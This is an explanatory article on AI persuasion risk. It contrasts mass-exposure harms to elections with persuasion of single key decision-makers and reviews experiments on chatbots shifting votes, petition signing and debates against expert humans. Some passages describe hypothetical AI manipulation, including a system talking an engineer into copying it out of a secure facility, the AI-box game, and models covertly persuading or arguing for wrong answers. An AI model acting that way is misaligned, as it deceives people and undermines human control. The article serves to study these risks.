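# AI Persuasion Risk: Mass Exposure or a Superhuman Persuader?

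## Two ways AI persuasion could harm a society

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, intend or do. The systems involved are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from very large amounts of text and can hold a conversation on almost any subject. Unlike an advertisement, which delivers one message to everyone who sees it, a chatbot can answer each person's objections as they raise them, and it can do so cheaply, at any hour, in millions of conversations at once. Researchers, governments and the companies that build these systems all treat persuasion as a possible source of serious harm, but they often have different harms in mind.

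Suppose ten million voters in one country use the same chatbot for news and advice, and its owner has trained it to describe one presidential candidate a little more favourably than the other. If this persuades one user in a hundred to switch to the favoured candidate, that candidate gains 100,000 votes and the other loses 100,000. The margin moves by 200,000 votes, which is enough to decide a close election.

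Suppose instead that a defence minister starts consulting an AI adviser during a border crisis. Over two weeks, its answers convince him that the neighbouring state is about to attack and that his own generals are hiding this from him. He orders a strike, which could happen even if nobody else in the country had used the system.

The election is an example of the mass-exposure route, in which harm comes from many ordinary conversations with AI and grows with the number of people who have them. The minister is an example of the key-person route, in which AI causes harm by swaying one or a few people whose decisions have great consequences. This route doesn't require wide adoption. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI puts both routes into a single definition, which covers manipulation that targets "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", in the wording reproduced in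 the European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025). A single definition is sensible for a legal text, but estimating the risk from each route requires quite different evidence.

### Persuasion, manipulation and "superhuman"

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" to mean changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject, and "manipulation" to mean bypassing that process through deception. Other definitions of manipulation are wider. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) includes messages that exploit cognitive biases, which are predictable errors in judgement. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adds that manipulation often works covertly, by hiding the influencer's intentions or playing on emotion. The *International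 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding.

These definitions can classify the same chatbot differently. If a chatbot states only true facts but selects them to favour one candidate, users can check every fact, so it is persuading under a narrow test of deception. But if they believe it is neutral, they do not understand how it is influencing them, so it is manipulating under the awareness test. The most useful working definition of manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Under that definition, the chatbot is manipulating users if it hides its slant, but may only be persuading them if a campaign's name appears at the top of the screen.

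Experiments seldom distinguish persuasion by good reasons from persuasion by tricks. They usually report a persuasive effect, which is the difference in attitude or behaviour between people who had a persuasive conversation and a control group who did not, typically in percentage points. Good reasons and tricks both increase this difference, so a large effect is not by itself a measure of harm. The distinction is perhaps less important in practice when an AI persuades a key person to make a disastrous decision, because there are few honest reasons for such a decision and the AI would probably have to deceive.

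People use "superhuman persuasion" to mean at least two things. In the weak sense, a superhuman persuader is more persuasive on average than the best human persuaders tested. In the strong sense, it can reliably get a chosen person to do a chosen act against that person's interest or duty. Models already meet the weak definition in text conversation. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 462* that they were more persuasive than expert humans across four experiments and 18,978 conversations. No one has publicly demonstrated superhuman persuasion in the strong sense.

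An AI system could be more persuasive than any human and still fail most of the time. "Superhuman" only means better than humans, who may be poor at persuading people to act against their own interests. If the best human persuader could get one official in a hundred to betray a trust, a system that succeeded with three in a hundred would be three times as good and would still fail with the other 97.

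Averages also conceal how much the effect varies from person to person, which is the most important thing to know for the key-person route. A mean shift of 5 points on a 100-point attitude scale could arise because everyone moved 5 points, or because one person in twenty moved the full 100 and the rest did not move. The two cases might have much the same effect on an election. For the minister, the first is close to harmless, while the second is a one-in-twenty chance of a complete change of mind, though nobody could predict whether he would be the one.

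People also risk more by acting on some requests than on others. Someone who tells a researcher after a chat that she now favours a higher minimum wage has given nothing up, while an official who breaks the law on a chatbot's advice may lose his career or his liberty. Results from the first kind of case are rather weak evidence about the second. No ethics board would let researchers test the second kind directly, so the lack of a demonstration is less reassuring than it looks.

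### What each route depends on

On the mass-exposure route the size of the harm depends on four quantities.

- The number of people reached. This is the number of people someone wants to influence multiplied by reach, the share of them who actually enter and stay in a persuasive conversation.
- The persuasive effect of one conversation.
- Retention, the share of that immediate effect which remains at a later date, such as polling day.
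- Opposing persuasion: what rival campaigns, friends, newspapers and other chatbots do in the other direction.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a campaign aims a chatbot at 10 million voters, one in ten of them starts a conversation and stays in it, support among those people rises by 4 percentage points, and half of that rise lasts until the vote. The campaign gains 10,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.04 × 0.5, or 20,000 voters. A rival with an equally good chatbot and equal reach could bring the net gain close to zero. Because these quantities are multiplied, a low value for any one of them shrinks the gain. Simon thinks the hard part is getting people's attention, which is a claim about reach, not about persuasive effect.

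The key-person route has a different list.

- Access: whether the system, or someone using it, gets into conversation with the person who matters.
- The chance of success, meaning the chance that the person then does the particular thing.
- Sufficiency: whether that one person's act is enough, or whether a second signature, a cabinet or a court stands in the way.
- Reversibility: whether anyone can undo the act once it has happened.

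These probabilities also multiply, each assuming that the previous step went the persuader's way. If the chance of access is 1 in 5, success 1 in 20, sufficiency 1 in 2, and nobody undoing the act in time 2 in 5, the overall chance is 1 in 500. These figures are again invented, but whether such a risk is acceptable depends on the stakes. A 1 in 500 risk is tolerable for a fraudulent payment and appalling for a war. The risk also rises if the persuader can try several decision-makers. How easily an act can be reversed varies enormously. A bank can sometimes recall a transfer within days, and a parliament can repeal a bad regulation, but an engineer who publishes the weights of a dangerous AI model, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot get them back.

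Persuasive effect and retention are important to the first list but hardly matter in the second. A 4-point increase in a minister's sympathy for a strike matters only if it leads him to order one, and he needs to stay persuaded just until he signs the order.

The two routes therefore depend differently on adoption. The effect of mass exposure adds up over conversations, so a slanted chatbot with twice as many users moves roughly twice as many votes, and one with few users moves almost none. Its influence would also tend to leave traces as it grew, such as usage figures, shifts in opinion polls, and odd election results. The key-person route doesn't require many users. A system able to talk one chosen engineer into copying it out of a secure facility only has to reach that engineer, and a developer's own staff talk to a new model before the public does. Such a capability could therefore have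 serious consequences while the model had only dozens of users.

Adoption still matters to the key-person route because it affects whether an AI can reach the people it would need to persuade. A head of government who never uses a chatbot is hard for one to reach, except through aides or messages that pass as human. If ministers, judges and central bankers come to rely routinely on AI assistants, access will no longer be much of an obstacle. The same widely used assistant could then be a danger on both routes.

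### Where the two concerns come from

The worry about mass exposure is older than chatbots. Its modern form owes much to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that, as newspapers revealed in 2018, had acquired data on tens of millions of Facebook users for political advertising. People were alarmed that a campaign might know each voter's weak points and write to each of them accordingly. Simon calls personalisation a recurrent worry ever since, although he notes that tailoring arguments to people's attitudes and demographics added little in what is probably the largest public experiment on AI persuasion. The worry has persisted in a different form because chatbots made long individual conversations nearly as cheap as advertisements.

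The key-person worry comes largely from the early debate over AI safety. In March 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, tested the claim that a person could always refuse to release an AI. He played an AI in a text chat and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to let it out.

In *Persuasion Tools*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 20 November 2020, Kokotajlo (2020) asked what would happen if tools for persuasion improved faster than people's defences against them. His examples ranged from chatbots with millions of daily users to a "coach" that would tell its owner how to win over one particular target, so the post belongs to both traditions. It is more moderate than its subtitle, "AI takeover without AGI or agency?", suggests. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across most mental work. Kokotajlo labelled the post speculation and thought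 it unlikely that AI propaganda would drive the world insane. He expected slow progress, improving defences, and some damage to society's shared ability to work out what is true.

Two executives brought the idea to a much larger public. On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to very strange outcomes. On 19 October 2026 Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, wrote that many people would get "one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences" and that he might be among them. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reproduces both posts. "One-shotted" is gaming slang for losing to a single blow, so Musk clearly meant persuasion in the strong sense. He named no model that could do this and described no case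 of it, as IBTimes UK pointed out in *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026), so his post is evidence only of what a well-placed person fears. Altman's post doesn't make clear which sense he meant. His prediction looks sound so far in the weak sense, but nothing has yet happened that would test it in the strong sense.

Altman has also worried about the other route. According to the notes to his interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, October 2025), accidental AI persuasion concerns him more than an intentional takeover. Accidental persuasion has no chosen target, and it would most plausibly come from a widely used product.

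Tadepalli distinguishes two threats. One is to elections and democratic institutions. The other is to human control over AI, since a system that cannot yet act in the world could convince humans to act for it.

### The argument from slow diffusion

Some researchers think that people alarmed about either kind of harm give too little weight to how slowly societies adopt new technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet. They argue that AI methods, applications and adoption each advance on their own timescale, and they expect the transformative effects to take decades. In a later, shorter restatement in their newsletter of the same name, they write that a long causal chain runs from capability to impact, and that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. People and institutions therefore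 have many places to step in.

This is a strong argument about the mass-exposure route, where the number of people reached depends on how widely AI has spread. In the same restatement they observe that AI manipulation of elections, which many had expected soon, had not happened. They also grant that most observers were surprised by the spread of AI companions and by the harm some users suffered from chatbots that flattered and agreed with them, so even gradual effects can be ones that nobody planned for.

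The argument from diffusion is much weaker against the key-person route, which needs so little diffusion. The rest of their case against that route is partly institutional. They hold that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, and rules that prevent any one person from launching a strike or emptying an account alone are limits of this kind. These rules affect whether persuading one person is enough to cause harm and whether the harm can be reversed, and they work however good the persuader is.

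The rest of their case is a prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams of humans with simple tools, at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Experiments in which models outperform professional canvassers at shifting opinions on public policy do not refute this, because changing one's view of a policy is not usually an act against one's interest. The prediction is close to a denial of the strong sense, but a system could in principle be far better than any human at such persuasion and still not be reliable.

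*ai is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that events are already falsifying the prediction. It cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was more persuasive than human opponents in most one-on-one debates when it could personalise its arguments. That result is about winning debates, so it supports only the weak sense. The reply also cites suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots, and a man who planned to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II and whom a companion chatbot may have encouraged. These cases are more relevant because the acts were plainly against the person's own interest. But they are individual tragedies with no comparison group, so they cannot show whether the chatbot caused the act, or whether a determined human would have had less influence on the same vulnerable person. They do count against the belief that what a chatbot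 says cannot matter in such cases.

Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, objects on more general grounds. He argues that nothing pushed evolution to maximize human abilities of this sort, so there is no reason to expect AI to stop near the human level. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *AI as Normal Technology* that human ability depends on tools, including AI, as well as biology, so progress in AI often improves human ability too.

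That may well protect their prediction, but it does little to reassure the minister in the example. If a human adviser using a good model can persuade as well as the model can alone, the gap between human and machine stays small while the pressure on the person being persuaded rises. The danger on the key-person route depends on that pressure. Someone could agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the gap and still expect officials to face far more skilled persuasion than their predecessors did.

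## Measure how far one conversation moves people

Researchers nearly all use the same kind of experiment to measure how far a conversation with AI changes people's minds. They recruit people online, often several thousand, and ask them to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree). They then randomly assign each person either to chat with a language model instructed to persuade them or to a control group. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again, and the researchers compare the groups.

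Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics and stubbornness, so a large difference between them at the end almost certainly comes from the conversation. Many researchers also use an active control, in which the control group has the same kind of AI conversation on a neutral topic. This accounts for any effect of chatting with a machine or answering the same question twice.

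Suppose eight people rate the statement "Towns should lower their speed limit to 20 miles an hour". These ratings are invented.

| Person | Conversation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Persuasive | 20 | 35 |
| B | Persuasive | 45 | 60 |
| C | Persuasive | 60 | 75 |
| D | Persuasive | 75 | 78 |
| E | Neutral | 25 | 30 |
| F | Neutral | 40 | 40 |
| G | Neutral | 55 | 60 |
| H | Neutral | 80 | 78 |

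The average in the persuasive group rises from 50 to 62, and the average in the control group rises from 50 to 52. The persuasive group would probably have risen by 2 points anyway, so the persuasive effect is 10 points.

The 10 points measure how far ratings moved, not the percentage of people who changed sides. If 50 is the dividing line, only B crossed it, so one in four of the persuasive group changed sides and nobody in the control group did. The same 10-point shift would have changed nobody's side if everyone had started at 20 and finished at 30, and everybody's if they had all started at 45 and finished at 55. To turn a shift in ratings into votes, you have to know how many people are close to the middle. It's simpler to ask people directly how they would vote, and the better election experiments collect both ratings and voting intentions.

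### The voter experiments in *Nature*

The most prominent election experiments are in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025). In the ten weeks before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans placed themselves on a scale from 0, for Kamala Harris, to 100, for Donald Trump, and named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them in a candidate. Each then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for Harris or Trump. The bots were told to be polite, use facts and respond to the particular person. They were also told to encourage their own candidate's supporters to vote and discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting.

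In 2025 the team ran similar experiments before national elections in Canada, where the bots argued for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, where they argued for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. The table compares people who talked to a bot supporting one candidate with people who talked to a bot supporting the other. The Canadian and Polish results are for the standard bots, but the samples also include people who talked to altered versions.

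| Election | Participants | Gap in 0–100 rating | Gap in stated vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points | Harris 3.1 pp, Trump 2.2 pp |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 points | Carney 8.4 pp, Poilievre 9.8 pp |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 points | Trzaskowski 9.5 pp, Nawrocki 6.3 pp |

None of these three experiments had a neutral control group, so each gap combines the effects of two bots that argued for opposite sides. If the bots were equally persuasive, each moved the average American by about 1.5 points and the average Canadian or Pole by about five.

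People who initially opposed the bot's candidate moved furthest. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris bot moved almost 4 points towards her, while Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump bot moved a little over 2 points towards him. But these changes are measured from people's own first ratings, and the scale itself can produce some of the movement, because someone who starts at 100 can only stay there or go down. In Canada, Carney supporters who said they were 100% certain to vote were 1.2 points less certain after talking to a bot urging them to vote. The bot is unlikely to have discouraged them. The gaps in the table avoid this problem because it affects both groups equally.

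Lin and colleagues also compared stated votes before and after the conversation. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among people who talked with a bot supporting her, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who talked with a bot supporting him. In Canada the gains were 5.0 points for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre. Among people who did not initially back the bot's candidate, support for that candidate rose by about 10 points in both Canada and Poland, the team reported in the peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025).

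The team suggested that the American effect was smaller because Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. A smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs fits this explanation. Among the 193 participants without a strong opinion on the measure, those who talked to the bot arguing for it finished 22.7 points more favourable than those who talked to the bot arguing against it. This experiment did have a control group for people with strong opinions. Compared with that group, strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards legalisation and strong supporters moved 5.6 points away. With only 99 strong opponents, though, the plausible range for their shift is 6 to 24 points.

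The Canadian and Polish experiments also tested what made the bots persuasive. When the researchers told the bots not to use facts or evidence, the gap between opposing bots fell from 10.0 points to about 4 in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2 in Poland. When they told the Polish bots to stop tailoring their arguments to the person, the gap fell by only 1.6 points, which could easily be chance. One referee called the no-facts instruction "extremely lobotomizing" because it also forbade rational argument and critical thinking. Some of the drop may come from those restrictions, so the experiment probably overstates how much facts alone contribute.

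Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that in all three countries, the bots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than the bots for their opponents. Yet they were not consistently more persuasive, and Lin's team found no association between accuracy and persuasiveness. This is some evidence that the bots did not depend on deception, although the experiments did not randomly assign bots to lie.

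### How this compares with ordinary campaigning

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. Some participants watched campaign advertisements and others watched a placebo. According to the corrected results in *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, the average advertisement raised the stated vote for the candidate it favoured by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty) of 0.7, so the effect cannot be distinguished from zero. Inattention does not explain the small effect, since where the researchers checked, more than nine in ten of those who saw the campaign advertisements recalled seeing them.

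These were survey experiments, so they are fairly comparable to the American chatbot experiment. Half of the American gap in stated votes is 1.1 to 1.5 points, so a chatbot was perhaps twice as effective as an advertisement, though both numbers are very uncertain. Lin's team conceded to the referees that their effects were not much larger than those of traditional advertising, particularly in the US presidential race. The Canadian and Polish effects look much larger, but the advertisements were all American, and Canadian or Polish voters might have responded more strongly to advertisements too.

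Field experiments, which test real campaigning on real voters, give an even lower estimate. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments and found an average effect of zero on whom Americans vote for in general elections. They then ran nine more, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold, and the average was again zero. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) later placed digital advertisements that people saw more than 1.1 million times and found a small effect on the Democratic share of the actual vote, measured by precinct.

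These results contradict the chatbot results less than they seem to. Lin's team measured opinions minutes after a conversation, whereas field experiments often measure them weeks later or count votes, after people have also heard from the other side. Mother Jones, summarising Kalla and Broockman, reported that advertising a few months before an election had looked promising but that its effect had worn off by election day. A fair comparison would measure both kinds of persuasion after the same delay.

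Some voters may also be persuadable even when the average effect is zero. Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers to voters' doors, ran experiments early in a campaign to find out which voters were persuadable, then concentrated on people like them. In one state this produced an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations compared with targeting by polls and intuition, according to the Scholars Strategy Network (2017). A company with records of millions of chatbot conversations could perhaps learn to do the same much more cheaply, though that is speculation. Even without such targeting, the small effects of advertising could decide a close election, Coppock says in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020).

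### Whether changed minds lead to action

Until recently, almost all the evidence on AI persuasion concerned opinions, and people often fail to act on their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on whether AI can also change what people do. The experiments ran in September 2025 and March 2026 and involved 14,779 British adults. Each participant received one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the welfare of pigs. Most then spent about seven minutes talking to a model, such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6, that was instructed to get them to sign without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The rest, an active control group, talked to a model about subjects such as recycling or antibiotics.

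The researchers counted a signature only if the person went to a separate page, entered a name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation and pressed the button. People who had talked to the persuasive models were 12.8 percentage points more likely to do this than the control group in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

The models also affected what people did with money, though less strongly. In the first experiment, participants could give part of a bonus of between 50p and £4 to the organisation behind the petition, and those who had talked to a persuasive model gave 8p more on average. When participants could later switch their donation to another charity, this group was 11.3 percentage points more likely to keep it with the original organisation. They also did slightly more of a tedious clicking task that raised money for the organisation,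 but this effect was not statistically significant when the researchers excluded the petition on child poverty.

Hackenburg and colleagues found little relationship between how much a model changed opinions and how many signatures it got. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Telling a model to provide information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions and the worst of the eight for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A combined strategy, which let the model choose among all the techniques, raised signing most, by 23.7 points.

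The null result is uncertain. With only fifteen conditions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55 by the usual approximation, and with eight strategies the range is wider still. All eight strategies also increased signing by similar amounts, which left little variation for opinion change to predict. The experiments don't support the assumption that the model with the largest effect on opinion ratings is also the best at getting people to act, but they can't rule out a moderate link.

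Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already supported it. Much of the models' effect came from getting sympathisers to act, which political scientists call mobilisation. Lin and colleagues found something similar in the US. The bots raised the stated likelihood of voting among supporters of the side they argued for by around 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, but had no detectable effect when they tried to discourage the other side's supporters from voting.

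Mobilisation matters on the mass-exposure route, because a campaign can win by getting more of its sympathisers to vote. We learn much less from it about the key-person route, since signing a petition you already agree with takes almost no effort.

Researchers can also observe choices directly when people shop. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers randomly chose one product in five to be sponsored, so shoppers choosing blindly would pick a sponsored product about 20% of the time. About 22% of participants chose one when the sponsored products only had a placement in search results, and 61.2% did when a chatbot actively promoted them. Telling the chatbot to hide that it was persuading people reduced the figure to 40.7%, still nearly double the search result. These effects are far larger than any in the election experiments, presumably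 because few people have a settled loyalty to one of five unfamiliar products.

### How the measurements can mislead

Almost everyone in these experiments was a volunteer paid to stay in the conversation, whereas a voter at home can close the window. Researchers can estimate separately how many people a chatbot would reach, but the volunteers may also respond differently from the people a campaign would reach. In Canada, people who trusted AI more moved further, and they are probably more likely to sign up for a study that involves talking to an AI. Lin's team acknowledged that people who choose to take part may show larger effects. People with a strong interest in politics, who might be the first to seek out a political chatbot, moved less.

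Participants may also say what they think the researchers want to hear. In the *Nature* experiments, they knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so they could easily guess which answer would count as a success. The petition experiments are the best evidence against this explanation, since few people would give a campaign group their name and email address just to please a researcher. Participants also moved much less after talking to the no-facts bots than after talking to the others. If they had only been polite, they should have moved about as much with both. Politeness may still have affected the ratings, but it is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

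The votes in these experiments are hypothetical. Lin's team told participants the purpose of the study before polling day to avoid influencing the real election. That was the right thing to do, but it means nobody can check whether people who said they would switch did so. A person who has just heard three rounds of argument for Harris, with no reply from the other side, may well say she would vote for her and then return to her usual party in November. Real petition signatures show that AI can affect what people do as well as what they say, but signing a petition takes a minute and involves no opposing candidate. The field experiments on advertising and canvassing, which counted real votes or followed voters through real campaigns, are a good reason to treat stated votes as an upper estimate.

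The size of the effect depends heavily on how firmly people already held their opinion. A pair of opposing bots produced a gap of 2.9 points on Harris against Trump and 22.7 points on psychedelics among people without strong views. Experimenters who choose obscure policy questions will therefore find large effects. It would be a mistake to apply those numbers to a presidential race, but they are probably the better guide to the many choices voters have hardly thought about, including ballot measures, local offices and party primaries.

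## Test whether a model out-persuades skilled humans

The experiments described so far measure how much an AI persuades people, but a skilled human might have persuaded them just as much. To find out, researchers have to give humans the same task, and the result depends heavily on whom they recruit, because a model can easily outperform unmotivated volunteers and still lose to professionals.

### Early comparisons

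In 2021, Noam Slonim and colleagues presented the first fully autonomous debating system, which debated promisingly but fell short against human experts (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, 2024 working paper).

That working paper grew into *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), the debate experiment that the LessWrong reply to Narayanan and Kapoor cites. Each of 900 Americans had one online debate of about ten minutes with either another participant or GPT-4, on a question such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The researchers randomly assigned each person a side and asked them to rate their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. In half of the conditions, they also gave one debater the opponent's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and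 political affiliation.

When GPT-4 had these details, it was clearly more persuasive than the human debaters, coming out ahead 64.4% of the time, leaving ties aside. Without the details, its lead over humans was small enough to be due to chance. The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the details than without them, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew this claim because of a calculation error. The corrected p-value is 0.07, which means a difference at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time even if the details had no effect. So the experiment doesn't settle whether personalisation helped.

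The humans in this contest also had little reason to try hard. According to the working paper, they earned £2.50 for about 16 minutes whether or not they persuaded anyone. Because everyone was defending a side, people tended to finish the debate more attached to it. Only GPT-4 with personal details about its opponent overcame this tendency. Someone asking a chatbot for advice is usually not defending a side in a debate.

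In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and rewarded them for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. The others chatted with a persuader, either a human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for.

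Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer the human persuader argued for 59.9% of the time. Many of them would have chosen the same answer without any persuasion, so the quiz scores are more informative. People working alone got 70.2% right. That fell to 62.4% when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55.1% when Claude did. Claude therefore lowered scores about twice as much as the humans did, even though the researchers had warned quiz takers that their partner's input might not be helpful.

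But Claude's lead over the human persuaders, which started at about 13 points, shrank by about one point with each question, mostly because people stopped believing Claude when it argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had stayed confident in a right answer that Claude argued against, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. Liu and colleagues found that the models' messages were more repetitive in style than the humans', which may have made the models' tactics easier to recognise.

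This is mildly reassuring about the key-person route. An AI adviser that has to mislead a minister for two weeks gives him many chances to catch it, and he could lose much of his trust in it after one mistake. But a quiz taker who happens to know the answer can spot a lie more easily than a minister can check whether his generals are hiding something.

The result also depended on the model. When Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, it was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders from the first experiment, though it was still better at persuading people toward wrong answers.

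*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the debate and quiz experiments, and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. The models were ahead by 0.02 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.05 behind to 0.09 ahead.

This apparent parity is an average over very different comparisons. Hölbling and colleagues estimated that about three quarters of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are much weaker than later models, and seven used a single written message with no conversation. Two measured only how persuasive people thought the messages were. Nearly half of the participants came from one study.

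When Hölbling and colleagues analysed these factors together, models did considerably better against humans in conversation than in single messages. But they warn that the analysis may be fitting noise. It fitted six parameters to only twelve results, and it implied that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Their search for studies ended in May 2025, so although the parity result fairly summarises the first generation of experiments, it is a poor guide to how current models perform in conversation.

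### Experts against AI in 2026

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tried much harder to give the humans a chance in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (June 2026, revised November 2026). Their team overlaps with the one behind the petition experiments. They ran four preregistered experiments, meaning that they published their plans before collecting the data, so they couldn't pick a flattering analysis afterwards. The experiments produced the 18,978 conversations that Clark reported on, which took place with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026.

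The first three experiments followed the usual design, with an active control group and ratings before and after. Each participant discussed one of ten British policy proposals, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, in a text conversation that typically lasted about 14 minutes. The researchers randomly matched participants with an AI or a human persuader without telling them which.

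The AI persuaders were recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers told them to persuade mainly by giving information, because this had worked best in earlier research. The human persuaders came from four groups.

| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect, in points out of 100 | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
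| 132 random laypeople | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | 21 days' notice, about 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 ordinary people who had competed over three weeks to change strangers' minds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the ten proposals, picking the ones they expected to argue best. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

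Most of the human persuaders had a strong financial incentive to win. In every group except the random laypeople, the best persuader received £1,000 and the next three received between £250 and £750. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, averaging about £8, based on how their persuasive effect compared with the AI's.

The AI moved people by about 13 points. The debaters achieved roughly two thirds of that effect, and the random laypeople a little over a third. The AI led on all ten proposals, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Its lead was largest among people who started out opposed. It was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 at the 75th. The lead was also slightly smaller among people who already knew a lot about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 for those who knew less.

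A few humans could be far more persuasive than the average, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each persuader in the first two experiments. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, 4.0 points below the AI's. But each debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, too few to measure one person's skill precisely, so the statistical method pulls individual estimates towards the group average. When the team removed that adjustment, three of the 318 scored significantly above the AI. Chance alone would produce about 16 such results if every persuader were exactly as good as the AI, so there is no sign that anyone in this group was better.

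This meets the weak sense of a superhuman persuader, at least for text conversations between strangers. The humans tested included competitive debaters, who train to impress judges under formal rules, and canvassers, who try to persuade people who are mostly indifferent. They did not include con artists, hostage negotiators or intelligence officers who recruit agents. The skills of those three groups would matter most on the key-person route. The canvassers did slightly worse than the tournament winners, which suggests that persuading a stranger by text takes a different skill from the one canvassers had spent years learning.

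### Why the AI won

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap by training the humans. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. It could also show them what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations.

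After a day of coaching, the debaters' messages were 19% longer and contained 54% more fact-checkable claims. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (plausible range −0.5 to 2.5). They trailed the AI in the same experiment by 4.1 points, down from 6.0. The coaching may therefore have helped a little, but it did not make the debaters competitive with the AI.

The researchers also tested a version of the AI that had to write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. Elite debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took around 95 seconds, while the unconstrained AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The constrained AI had the same estimated effect as the coached debaters, with a plausible difference of no more than 1.7 points either way. The unconstrained AI beat the constrained one by 4.2 points.

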